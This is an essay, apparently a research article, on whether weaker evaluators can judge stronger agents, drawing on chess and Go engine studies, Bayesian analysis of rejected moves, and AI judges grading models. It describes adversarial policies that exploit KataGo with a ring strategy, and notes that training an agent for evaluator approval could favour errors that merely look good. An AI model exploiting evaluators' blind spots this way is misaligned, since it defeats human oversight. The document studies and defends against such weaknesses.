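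The model behind that study explains the pattern without assuming a search horizon. It treats a player's estimate of a move as the true value plus a random error, which grows once the move's complexity exceeds the player's skill. The player accepts the first move whose estimate passes a threshold between the values of a draw and a win. Winning moves have true values above the threshold and losing moves have true values below it, so larger errors more often put a move's estimate on the wrong side. An evaluator with no bias against sacrifices would therefore still reject more good moves as they became more complex. Salant and Spenkuch found large differences between titled and untitled players only in positions where even the quickest win took many moves.

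Rejecting a good move can also be sensible for the person who rejects it. Two moves with the same engine value may differ greatly in how hard they are to follow up. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, measured this by the entropy of the engine's best line, which is low when the moves are forced and high when there are several viable alternatives. All but expert players struggled with high-entropy lines, especially where the engine put the advantage at less than one pawn, as it did in about two-thirds of positions. A club player may therefore be right that he would lose after a particular rook move, even if the engine would not. Whether he is wrong to reject the move depends on who plays the rest of the game.

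### Mistakes that take longer to expose

*Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) describes a trap that caught a strong player, from the 2008 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand. Kramnik made a capture with his knight that a beginner might dismiss because Black's queen could take the knight. A stronger player would see that White wins the piece back and comes out a pawn ahead. Stockfish's value for the capture was positive at every depth from 9 to 14. At depth 15 the engine found Anand's reply, a knight move five turns later that made one of Black's pawns unstoppable. The beginner would have been right to reject the capture, but for the wrong reason, while a stronger player would have misjudged it unless they looked far enough ahead to see Anand's reply.

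Regan and Biswas looked for the same pattern in more than 17,500 games from 2010 to 2014, with over a million analysed moves. They selected mistakes that the engine scored higher at low search depths than at high ones. For each rating level, they then found the depth at which the engine's average score for the best move overtook its average score for the move played. This depth was near zero for novices and rose steadily with rating, to just above 10 for the best players, but time pressure lowered it.

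Below the crossover, the mistake looks better on average than the correct move. An evaluator with a shorter lookahead than the agent is therefore liable to accept the agent's mistake and reject the move the agent should have played. These are averages, and many individual mistakes are easier or harder to expose. A weak player with an engine may do better, because, as Regan notes, computers reach depth 10 in milliseconds.

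### What people call brilliant

People admire deep moves, at least after the game, and annotators mark the best with two exclamation marks. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked as brilliant. For comparison, they used 1,637 moves marked as good and 4,518 with other annotations that did not call the move bad.

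Two engines, Leela Chess Zero and Maia, evaluated each position. Maia uses the same design as Leela but learned from human games, in this case by players rated about 1900. Each engine searched 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes, or positions in the game tree. After ten nodes, both engines tended to give brilliant moves a poor chance of winning. Their estimates rose as the search grew, and Leela's ended up higher for brilliant moves than for other moves. Maia's estimate for brilliant moves stayed well below Leela's even in the larger searches.

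Zaidi and Guerzhoy trained a neural network to predict the label from the engines' estimates and the shape of their search trees. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on brilliant and on other moves, was 79 percent. They then changed Maia's estimate after each move to a guaranteed loss and kept everything else the same. The network's score for brilliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.026 on average, a small but statistically clear effect. When the strong engine's rating is the same, a lower rating from the weaker engine makes a "brilliant" label more likely.

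The study measures perceived brilliance. The annotators were anonymous, and some may have had an engine running or known that the game was famous, so their labels do not show what they would have spotted during play. The study also left out moves annotated as bad, so its network learned to tell admired moves from decent ones but not brilliant moves from blunders, which is what the club player needs to do with the rook move. The network had access to Leela's deep search, which a weaker evaluator would not have.

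The 79 percent figure can overstate even how well the network predicts labels. It correctly flagged 71 percent of brilliant moves and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the others. Brilliant moves made up 12 percent of the annotated sample, and at that frequency only about 39 percent of the flagged moves would have the brilliant label.

The word "brilliant" has no fixed meaning in chess. Chess.com reserves it for good piece sacrifices. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) distinguishes brilliance from creativity and compares each move with those in earlier games. This comparison tests for novelty, so an obvious move could pass.

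*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from stronger judges. The researchers scored how counter-intuitive a puzzle's solution is by comparing shallow and deep searches, much as swing does, and tuned the score with human feedback. The depth at which Stockfish first found the solution contributed most to the score. Only 2.1 percent of Lichess puzzles met their standard. They then trained a program to generate puzzles that would meet it, and human experts rated the results as more counter-intuitive than composed puzzles from books. Differences between shallow and deep searches therefore give some indication of what surprises people, although tuning the score with human feedback produced some of that agreement.

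### What an evaluator can do alone

Searching deeper would help, but the number of lines multiplies with every ply. Berliner's program limited this growth by keeping only 1.5 to 3 branches per position on average, and it regularly reached ten plies. But an evaluator that selects branches this way must discard moves before examining them properly, and a sacrifice typically looks safe to discard.

Where the search stops matters as well as how deep it goes. One early safeguard extended the program's chosen line by two plies to check that the advantage remained. Berliner objected that this exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two. The club player can apply this by following the rook line until no checks, captures or unanswered threats remain, instead of stopping after a set number of moves.

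An evaluator can also check whether its verdict is still changing as it searches deeper. When Zaidi and Guerzhoy gave a simple classifier only the winning chances from the largest searches, it reached 61 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 68 percent when it had the chances from all five search sizes. The classifier was still predicting perceived brilliance, but the smaller searches added information. If a sacrifice looks less bad with every extra ply, the evaluator has a reason to wait before rejecting it. It also has a reason to wait before accepting an attractive move that looks worse as the search deepens.

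A verdict that stays the same as the search deepens proves much less than one that changes. The invented trap looks perfect for three depths in a row, and Kramnik's capture looked good for six. An evaluator has to search past the depth where its verdict settles to identify that depth, and even then the next ply may reverse the verdict again. Unless the line ends in checkmate or reaches an ending covered by exact tables, the evaluator's search can show that a verdict is unsettled but not that it is final. Further evidence has to come from outside the position, such as the agent's known strength or its record over many decisions.

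## Is a surprising decision more likely to be brilliant or mistaken?

The answer depends heavily on who made the decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess opponent described on Arbital. Suppose the club player is facing Deep Blue and writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. If the player gives a rook sacrifice a 1 percent chance, then as far as the player can tell, Deep Blue and RandomBlue are equally likely to play it.

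If RandomBlue played the sacrifice, the player should expect to win sooner than before, because RandomBlue happened to draw a move that the player had good reason to think poor. If Deep Blue played it, the player should expect to lose sooner. Deep Blue picks the move with the highest value in its search, so the sacrifice must have scored higher than every alternative, including the move the player expected.

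Suppose the player gave the opponent a 60 percent chance of winning after a quiet move and a 30 percent chance after a sacrifice, and the opponent then played the sacrifice. Both estimates can be right if the opponent is RandomBlue, but not if it is Deep Blue, provided its search is sound. Either the quiet move has a flaw or the sacrifice is better than it looks. Arbital argues that the second is usually the main explanation, because an unlikely move had to beat all its rivals, not just one.

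The player's forecast of the move is the same for both opponents, so the difference lies in what the player cannot calculate. Someone who could follow every line to its end would know how good the sacrifice was without considering who chose it. The player also can't use the surprise to identify the opponent, because the move was equally probable in both cases, and so has to identify the opponent some other way.

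### Efficiency relative to an evaluator

In the extreme case, an evaluator should always assume that an agent's surprising decision is a good one. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls such an agent efficient relative to the evaluator, meaning that within some domain it never makes a real error that the evaluator could systematically predict. An agent is epistemically efficient if the evaluator can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one the evaluator can think of.

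An efficient agent can still be wrong. Arbital compares its estimates to the price of a heavily traded share. The price may turn out to have been much too high, but someone who claims to know this a month ahead, from public information, is probably mistaken. Similarly, a superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a person should not expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10 percent too high.

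Arbital advises ordinary chess players to treat a modern engine as instrumentally efficient relative to themselves. A club player who thinks they have found a better move than the engine's should conclude that their idea is flawed. This advice applies to players thinking unaided. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* adds the condition that people can no longer detect a systematic departure from winning moves "without machine assistance", which leaves open what they could detect with an engine of their own.

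Arbital acknowledges that even chess engines are not yet so strong that every apparent mistake must be clever, and that a grandmaster with hours to think may be able to identify a real one. Much weaker players can also sometimes recognise in advance the kind of position an engine will misjudge, such as a fortress. Most evaluators therefore need a way to reason about agents that are usually, but not always, right.

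### What a rejection is worth

Bayes' rule provides one. Let *e* be the share of the agent's decisions that are mistakes, *c* the share of those mistakes that the evaluator rejects, and *f* the share of good decisions that it rejects as well. The probability that a rejected decision really is a mistake is

P(mistake | rejected) = e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·f)

Suppose the agent errs in 2 percent of its decisions, and the evaluator rejects 80 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the good decisions. In 1,000 decisions, the evaluator rejects 16 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 good decisions, so only 14 percent of its 114 rejections are correct. If the agent instead erred in 20 percent of its decisions, the same evaluator would reject 160 errors and 80 good decisions, and 67 percent of its rejections would be correct.

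The evaluator is equally skilled in both cases, and its rejection multiplies the odds of a mistake by *c*/*f*, which is 8. The odds rise from 1:49 to 8:49 for the stronger agent and from 1:4 to 2:1 for the weaker one. At these rates, a rejected move is more likely to be bad than good only if the agent errs in more than one in nine decisions.

This is consistent with the lesson of RandomBlue, although the two seem to conflict. When the evaluator rejects a move by the stronger agent, that move is seven times as likely to be a mistake as the agent's average move. It is still probably good, and if it is, the evaluator has undervalued it.

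It is generous to assume that an evaluator catches 80 percent of a much stronger agent's errors. The table varies that percentage and keeps the false-alarm rate at 10 percent.

| Agent's error rate | Evaluator rejects 80% of errors | Rejects 10% of errors | Rejects 5% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 11% |

In the middle column, the evaluator rejects errors and good moves equally often, so a rejected move is as likely to be a mistake as any other move. In the last column, a rejection is mild evidence that the move is good.

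An evaluator that looks fewer moves ahead than a strong engine tends to accept the engine's deep mistakes and reject its sound sacrifices. Training an agent to win the evaluator's approval could make this worse, because the training would favour errors that look good to the evaluator.

### Deep Blue's rook move

In the first game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, the program was in a hopeless position after 43 moves. It then played a rook move that made no sense to him, according to NBC News' *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*. Murray Campbell, one of the program's engineers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched to a very bad one at the last second. He blamed a bug that made the program play a random move.

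Deep Blue therefore behaved much like RandomBlue for one turn. Inferring a deep plan from the program's strength was reasonable when Deep Blue was working properly, but it was a mistake for this move because the program had malfunctioned.

The bug is fairly well attested, since Campbell was at the match and described it himself, although years later. The move's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. According to Boyd (2015), the writer Nate Silver argued in a 2012 book that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic in it. His theory was that Kasparov then overestimated the program and missed a chance to draw the second game, but he didn't know whether this was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard passed on a flat denial, saying that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect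 on Kasparov's later play. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats the supposed effect on the match as speculation and notes that the programmers fixed the bug before the second game.

Greengard gave Foo a different explanation of what went wrong. In game two, Kasparov set the kind of trap that computers had always fallen for, but Deep Blue avoided it and played a very strong move. This fits what Kasparov wrote after the match, that the machine had refused a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger" (quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*, 2014). Later in the game, Deep Blue made a bad move that would have let Kasparov draw, but he resigned. Greengard said Kasparov might have tried the drawing line against a person, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

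On this account, Kasparov was right to think more highly of Deep Blue after its strong move, but he went too far and treated it as though it were efficient relative to a world champion. The stakes should also have made him less deferential. Resigning scored nothing, while playing on could have earned him half a point and at worst would have tired him a little, so even a small chance that the program had made a mistake was worth testing.

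### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game became the standard example of a machine's brilliance. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved decisive. The company put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, in a statement that History of Information reproduces.

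AlphaGo's victory in that game is weak evidence that any single move was good, and Google DeepMind is not a neutral judge. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides better evidence. It had KataGo analyse the game and found that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first, then played the same move. This suggests that the commentators were wrong when they first judged the move to be a mistake.

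Two games later, Lee surprised AlphaGo with move 78, which Google DeepMind gives the same 1-in-10,000 chance of being played as AlphaGo's move 37. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes tweets about AlphaGo's reply by Demis Hassabis, who led the team that designed the program. He said that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when its value network, which estimates its chances of winning, still put them at about 70 percent. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87.

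The people watching had no quick way to recognise the error either. AlphaGo followed it with several baffling moves, and commentators wondered whether these were blunders or unusual plans that would help later. Their doubt was reasonable after move 37. Hassabis could resolve it during the game because, unlike the commentators, he could see the program's own estimate falling.

*Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that leading members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake the next day. Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, had gone over the game and become convinced that Lee's celebrated move 78 didn't actually work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports him, reporting that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after the move. Move 78 succeeded because of the opponent it was played against,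 as Friedel's king move did against the chess computer in 1983. Observers had misjudged both players' moves, and they took longer to doubt Lee's than to notice AlphaGo's mistake.

After the fifth game, Hassabis said that AlphaGo seemed to have made "quite a big mistake" early on before it recovered to win, according to DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*. The match report in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) was less sure, and allowed that the move "could have been a creative and effective new move". Nobody resolved the question at the time, and even the company that built AlphaGo could not tell from the move and the result whether it was a mistake or a good move that looked like one.

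These stories don't show how often a surprising decision by AlphaGo was a mistake. People remember them because they were exceptional, and calculating an error rate would require looking at the thousands of unremarkable decisions around them too.

### When the amateur is right

Researchers deliberately searching for errors have found a kind of mistake that amateurs can see but very strong programs miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond, but during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

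After blocking the early-passing trick, the researchers trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough by Wang and colleagues' estimate to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

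The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single scale of strength can rank amateurs, the adversary and KataGo. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. An evaluator who trusted these estimates would have been misled until it was too late.

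One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions where the ring was already forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, a modified version of the adversary won 47 percent of its games against a newly defended network.

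Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence.

| Defence | Result against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|
| More training on dangerous positions | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost 81% of games at 512 positions per move |
| A different type of neural network | Also lost to ring-shaped attacks |

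In each round of the second defence, the program learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95 percent of games. But a new adversary then defeated the finished program after training with less than 5 percent of the program's training computation. Most of the reliable attacks still involved a ring, but changed its size or the stones inside it. These changes were enough to defeat the programs' defences, although Tseng and colleagues judged that they hardly affect how difficult the positions are for people.

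Someone who knows about the ring can repeatedly predict real errors by KataGo, so KataGo is superhuman at Go without being efficient relative to amateurs. A reply in the discussion below Arbital's entry on efficiency assumes that a program must be efficient at chess to play it at a superhuman level, but that inference fails in Go, at least.

When applying Bayes' rule, the evaluator should use the agent's error rate for the kind of decision at hand. KataGo may err rarely overall but very often when a ring is forming. Suppose it errs in half of such positions, and the evaluator, as in the earlier example, rejects 80 percent of errors and 10 percent of good moves. Then 89 percent of the evaluator's rejections in those positions would be correct. Amateurs would probably do better, because the danger is easy for them to see. However, the experiments tested whether people could avoid the trap in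 their own games, which is similar to judging KataGo's moves but not the same.

Such positions are rare in KataGo's ordinary play, so these results don't show that amateurs can judge it well. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Tseng and colleagues tested networks up to May 2024, so their figures may not apply to the strongest Go programs now.

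### Finding an error without knowing the right answer

To recognise a dangerous ring, an evaluator must already know a relevant fact about Go. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a method that needs less knowledge, in which the evaluator compares an agent's answers to related questions. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one forecast is wrong, and the evaluator can tell without knowing anything about football teams.

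The general rule is that whenever certain inputs stand in a relation *P*, their true answers must stand in a relation *Q*. The evaluator looks for inputs that satisfy *P* and answers that violate *Q*. For chess, Fluri and colleagues used four such rules:

- Rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with whose turn it is, leaves the player to move with the same chances.
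- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.
- Making the engine's own recommended move should hardly change it either, since the engine is supposed to have assumed that move already.

They applied these checks to Leela Chess Zero, which rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
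|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

If two positions must have the same value but their ratings differ by 0.5, at least one rating is off by 0.25 or more, whatever the true value is, though the evaluator doesn't learn which one. Large failures were rare, as one would expect of a very strong engine, but 0.09 percent of 200,000 positions is still about 180.

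Some of these failures would have decided games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate. The club player could check for this kind of mistake in the engine's sacrifice by making the move and letting the engine evaluate the new position.

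More search helped Leela only slowly. Examining eight times as many positions reduced its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the inconsistency larger. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. They found failures in Stockfish too, although most of its ratings differed by no more than 0.25.

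The same method works where nobody has an answer key. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events, and in 10.9 percent of cases its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. They also asked an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to make bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but granted it to a version of the same suspect with a worse criminal record. At least one decision in each of those 78 pairs must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

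Passing such a check proves very little. A program that rated every chess position as 0 would pass all four perfectly. If an agent errs 2 percent of the time, and a check catches 1 percent of those errors and never flags a good decision, passing lowers the chance of an error only to 1.98 percent. Consistency on one check also may not carry over to another. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, which cut large failures on the check that uses such pairs from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. But on a check that only reworded the question, failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

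If a check shows that an answer breaks a rule all correct answers follow, the answer is wrong, however rarely the agent makes mistakes. An evaluator's dislike of a move is only weak evidence of a mistake, because evaluators dislike some good moves too.

### When to defer

The most useful thing for the club player to find out now seems to be whether the engine that gave up its rook was playing at full strength or at a low level, which the first section didn't specify. If the player catches errors as often as the evaluator in the example, a rejection is probably wrong if the engine errs in 2 percent of its moves, but probably right if it errs in 20 percent. Checking the engine's settings may therefore help the player more than studying the position for another hour.

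The player's choice also depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that the move is a mistake, overruling the engine makes sense when

p × (harm if a mistake stands) > (1 − p) × (loss from replacing a good move)

If a surprising move has a 14 percent chance of being a mistake, rejecting it is worthwhile only when the harm from accepting a mistake is more than about six times the loss from rejecting a good move. At 67 percent, the harm needs to be only about half the loss. The formula assumes that the player has a sound replacement. A club player gains nothing by rejecting the engine's move and playing a blunder instead.

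Deference is therefore reasonable when the agent is working normally, under conditions like those in which it earned its reputation, and the evaluator's only objection is that the decision looks bad. The case for deferring is much weaker when an opponent may be steering the agent towards a known weakness, or when the agent shows signs of a malfunction. It is also weaker when the evaluator has a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on out-calculating the agent, such as a failed consistency check or an exact table for an ending. Deference also assumes that the agent shares the evaluator's goals. Miller and colleagues' hostile adviser could be efficient by its own preferences, and an evaluator who deferred to it would then be very likely to lose.

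A second program can help check a surprising move, as KataGo's analyses of the AlphaGo games show, but the check is less independent when both programs learned in similar ways. Wang and colleagues report that people have used the ring strategy to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these programs share the weakness because they learned largely by playing against themselves and may seldom have encountered anything like this strategy.

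## Can a weaker evaluator judge a stronger agent over many decisions?

The club player who cannot judge one rook sacrifice could still grade an engine's moves over a hundred games. Many of the grades would be wrong. But if the errors go in both directions, they partly cancel, and the average can be far more reliable than any single grade. Whether this works depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly by ranking the world chess champions with an engine that was weaker than many of them.

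### Crafty grades the champions

*Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used the open-source chess engine Crafty, rated about 2620, to grade fourteen champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, to Vladimir Kramnik. It covered only title matches, with more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 games.

From the 12th move of each game, Crafty searched 12 plies, or 13 in endgames, and valued both the move it preferred and the move the champion played. A champion's score is the average gap between the two values, in pawns:

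mean loss = Σ |value of best move − value of move played| / number of moves

This method is called average-difference scoring, and a lower score is better. Guid and Bratko excluded a move when Crafty scored both that move and its own preferred move as more than two pawns away from equality. A player who is winning easily often chooses a safe move over the best one, and a player who is losing may gamble, so counting such moves would penalize sensible decisions.

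| Champion | Mean loss | Mean loss on positions of average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.1008 | 0.1110 |
| Kramnik | 0.1058 | 0.1053 |
| Karpov | 0.1275 | 0.1286 |
| Kasparov | 0.1292 | 0.1303 |
| Fischer | 0.1383 | 0.1365 |
| Tal | 0.1492 | 0.1462 |
| Euwe | 0.1777 | 0.1745 |
| Steinitz | 0.2300 | 0.2219 |

The scores agreed well with the results of the games, with a correlation of 0.89 between the difference in two opponents' mean losses and the outcome of their game. Crafty's scores therefore measured something that matters for winning, although this doesn't show that they could rank champions who were close in strength.

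The last column of the table adjusts for a problem that Guid and Bratko noticed themselves. Calm players get into fewer positions where they can go badly wrong, so they score better without necessarily being stronger. Guid and Bratko measured a position's complexity by adding up the gaps between Crafty's evaluations of the best and second-best moves at each search depth where its top-rated move changed. José Raúl Capablanca's positions were the simplest, and those of Steinitz and Mikhail Tal were the most complex. When Guid and Bratko calculated how each champion would have done on the same mix of positions, Kramnik overtook Capablanca and Boris Spassky fell from fifth place to ninth.

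However, the correction relies on the same weak engine. A combination too deep for Crafty to find at 12 plies adds nothing to the position's measured complexity. Five years later, Guid and Bratko still considered the problem of unequal difficulty not completely resolved.

### Was Crafty too weak?

Many readers objected that a program rated 2620 could not grade stronger players. Riis (2006) made the most detailed case in *Computer analysis of world champions*, arguing that the scores measure how closely each champion's play matched Crafty's. The method would rank Crafty itself first, and it would tend to rank engines rated above 2700 in reverse order of strength, because stronger engines tend to agree with Crafty less.

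Riis also gave examples of strong moves that Crafty marked down. At 12 plies, it counted Garry Kasparov's crushing bishop move against Nigel Short in 2001 as an error of more than two pawns, and did not rank it among its 20 best moves. It counted a rook capture by Bobby Fischer as an error of 0.41 pawns, though according to Riis it was the only clear win. He found no move by Capablanca that Crafty misjudged as badly. Neither example came from a title match, so neither affected the published scores, but similar errors could have.

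Guid and Bratko replied with a small model, which Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, sets out. Suppose each position has one best move and *n* worse ones. A player finds the best move with probability *p* and the engine finds it with probability *q*. When either goes wrong, each of the worse moves is equally likely. The engine credits the player if both find the best move, or if both choose the same wrong one, so the player's measured accuracy is

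p′ = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n

If three players find the best move 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time in positions with ten worse moves, an engine that finds it 70 percent of the time will score their accuracy at 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 percent. All three figures are far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is only as strong as the engine gets no advantage. In this model, the ranking stays correct as long as *q*, the engine's chance of finding the best move, is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of worse moves. The engine therefore only has to do better than choosing at random.

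The model assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the players' mistakes. Regan and colleagues point out that they may not be, and that if they are related, the measured spread of a player's scores contains an extra term that depends on how the two kinds of mistake vary together. The mistakes are likely to be related. Biswas and Regan found that people tend to miss moves that look poor in a shallow search, and a shallow engine misses the same moves. If a weaker player and the engine both overlook a deep sacrifice, the engine gives the weaker player's move a good score and a stronger player who finds the sacrifice a worse one.

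### Other depths and stronger engines

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested the ranking by repeating it with Crafty searching to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. The deepest searches made a much stronger evaluator than the shallowest, since Ken Thompson had found in 1982 that one extra ply could add more than 200 rating points to a program. Champions whose scores differed clearly from the others' kept their places even at two or three plies. The researchers also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions for each player, and Capablanca had the best score in 95 percent of the combinations of sample and depth.

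The order was much less certain among players with similar scores. Fourteen champions make 91 pairs, and a statistical test could separate the two players in 48 of them at 95 percent confidence. Of those 48 pairs, 23 involved Capablanca or Kramnik. The test separated Capablanca from all thirteen others and Kramnik from ten of the remaining twelve. Among those twelve, it separated only 25 of 66 pairs.

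In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko then report tests with Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, all stronger engines than Crafty. They gave each engine at least 1,000 positions from Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, and more than 20,000 from the other champions. Every engine at every search depth ranked Capablanca ahead of the other champions taken together, Euwe behind them and Steinitz last.

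When Guid and Bratko repeated the full ranking with Rybka 3, searching up to 10 plies, most of the order also stayed the same. However, Kasparov now ranked ahead of Anatoly Karpov, who had ranked higher at every depth with Crafty, and Fischer did considerably better than he had with Crafty. They concluded that an engine's style may affect the ranking, but only to a limited extent.

Fischer had only about 600 positions in the data, against more than 5,000 for Karpov. If Crafty undervalued just ten of Fischer's moves by a pawn each, correcting them would lower his mean loss by about 0.017 and lift him from eighth place to third. Regan and colleagues also raise the possibility that Rybka 3's developers may have tuned its evaluation on Fischer's games. Nobody has shown that they did, but such tuning could make the engine favour him for reasons unrelated to his strength.

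Regan and colleagues also objected that the ranking changed with search depth, so there was no reason to treat the order at 12 plies as final, even if the players at the extremes seemed established. Guid answers that the players who changed places were probably about equally good. This is reasonable for near-ties such as Karpov and Kasparov, but it also implies that the method can identify only the players at the extremes and cannot order those in the middle.

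Later researchers mostly avoided the problem by using better engines. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) recommends an engine so much stronger than the best human players that it is "relatively omniscient". *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes how Jean-Marc Alliot used a strong engine to analyse over two million positions from 26,000 games of the world champions. A stronger engine makes fewer errors, but it doesn't remove the advantage of players who prefer simple positions. Riis had predicted that even with a much better engine, Capablanca would still look far stronger than Tal.

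### How many decisions are enough?

If the losses on single moves have a standard deviation of σ, the average over *N* independent moves has a standard error of σ/√N, so an evaluator needs four times as many moves to halve the error. The difference between two players' averages, with *N* moves each, has a standard error of σ√(2/N).

Suppose that σ is 0.5 pawns and the two players really differ by 0.03 pawns a move. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.015, so

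N = 2 × (0.5 / 0.015)² ≈ 2,200

positions for each player. Even then, chance would push the measured difference below the two-standard-error mark about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator would need roughly 4,400 positions each.

The table applies the two-standard-error calculation to some of Crafty's scores, using Regan and colleagues' estimate of 25 usable positions in a game of average length.

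| Pair | Difference in mean loss | Positions per player | Games per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca and Steinitz | 0.1292 | 120 | 5 |
| Capablanca and Karpov | 0.0267 | 2,800 | 110 |
| Karpov and Kasparov | 0.0017 | 690,000 | 28,000 |

Five games would be enough to tell Capablanca from Steinitz, but the difference that the chess engine Crafty measured between Karpov and Kasparov is so small that nobody could collect enough games to separate them. When Charles Sullivan analysed the complete careers of the world champions in 2007 and 2008, he had 18,785 games in total.

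These figures are optimistic because they treat each move as independent. A player who misjudges a plan may make five poor moves in a row for the same reason, and the evaluator learns little more from those five moves than from one.

More data also doesn't correct a systematic bias in the evaluator's grades. Suppose an attacking player makes one sound sacrifice in every hundred moves, and the engine wrongly scores each one as a two-pawn loss. This adds 0.02 pawns to the player's mean loss however many moves the engine grades, so grading more moves only increases confidence in a wrong estimate.

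Guid checked whether Crafty's bias affected every player equally, since such a bias wouldn't change their ranking. He treated Crafty's scores at 12 plies as correct and found that shallower searches were off by about the same amount for every champion. This is good evidence that searching a few plies less doesn't favour any of them. But the test can't detect a bias that remains at 12 plies, which is the kind Riis had complained about.

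### When one AI model grades another

AI developers have a similar problem when they use one language model to grade another's answers. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheap judge to grade most answers. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much expert work such a judge can save when it may be weaker than the model it grades.

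They first proved that a weaker judge can completely reverse a ranking, much as Riis had feared. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 questions right, where each question has two possible answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge grades both models against its own answers. It gives A a score of 95, because it agrees with A on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong. It gives B only 85, because it disagrees with B on 15 questions that B gets right.

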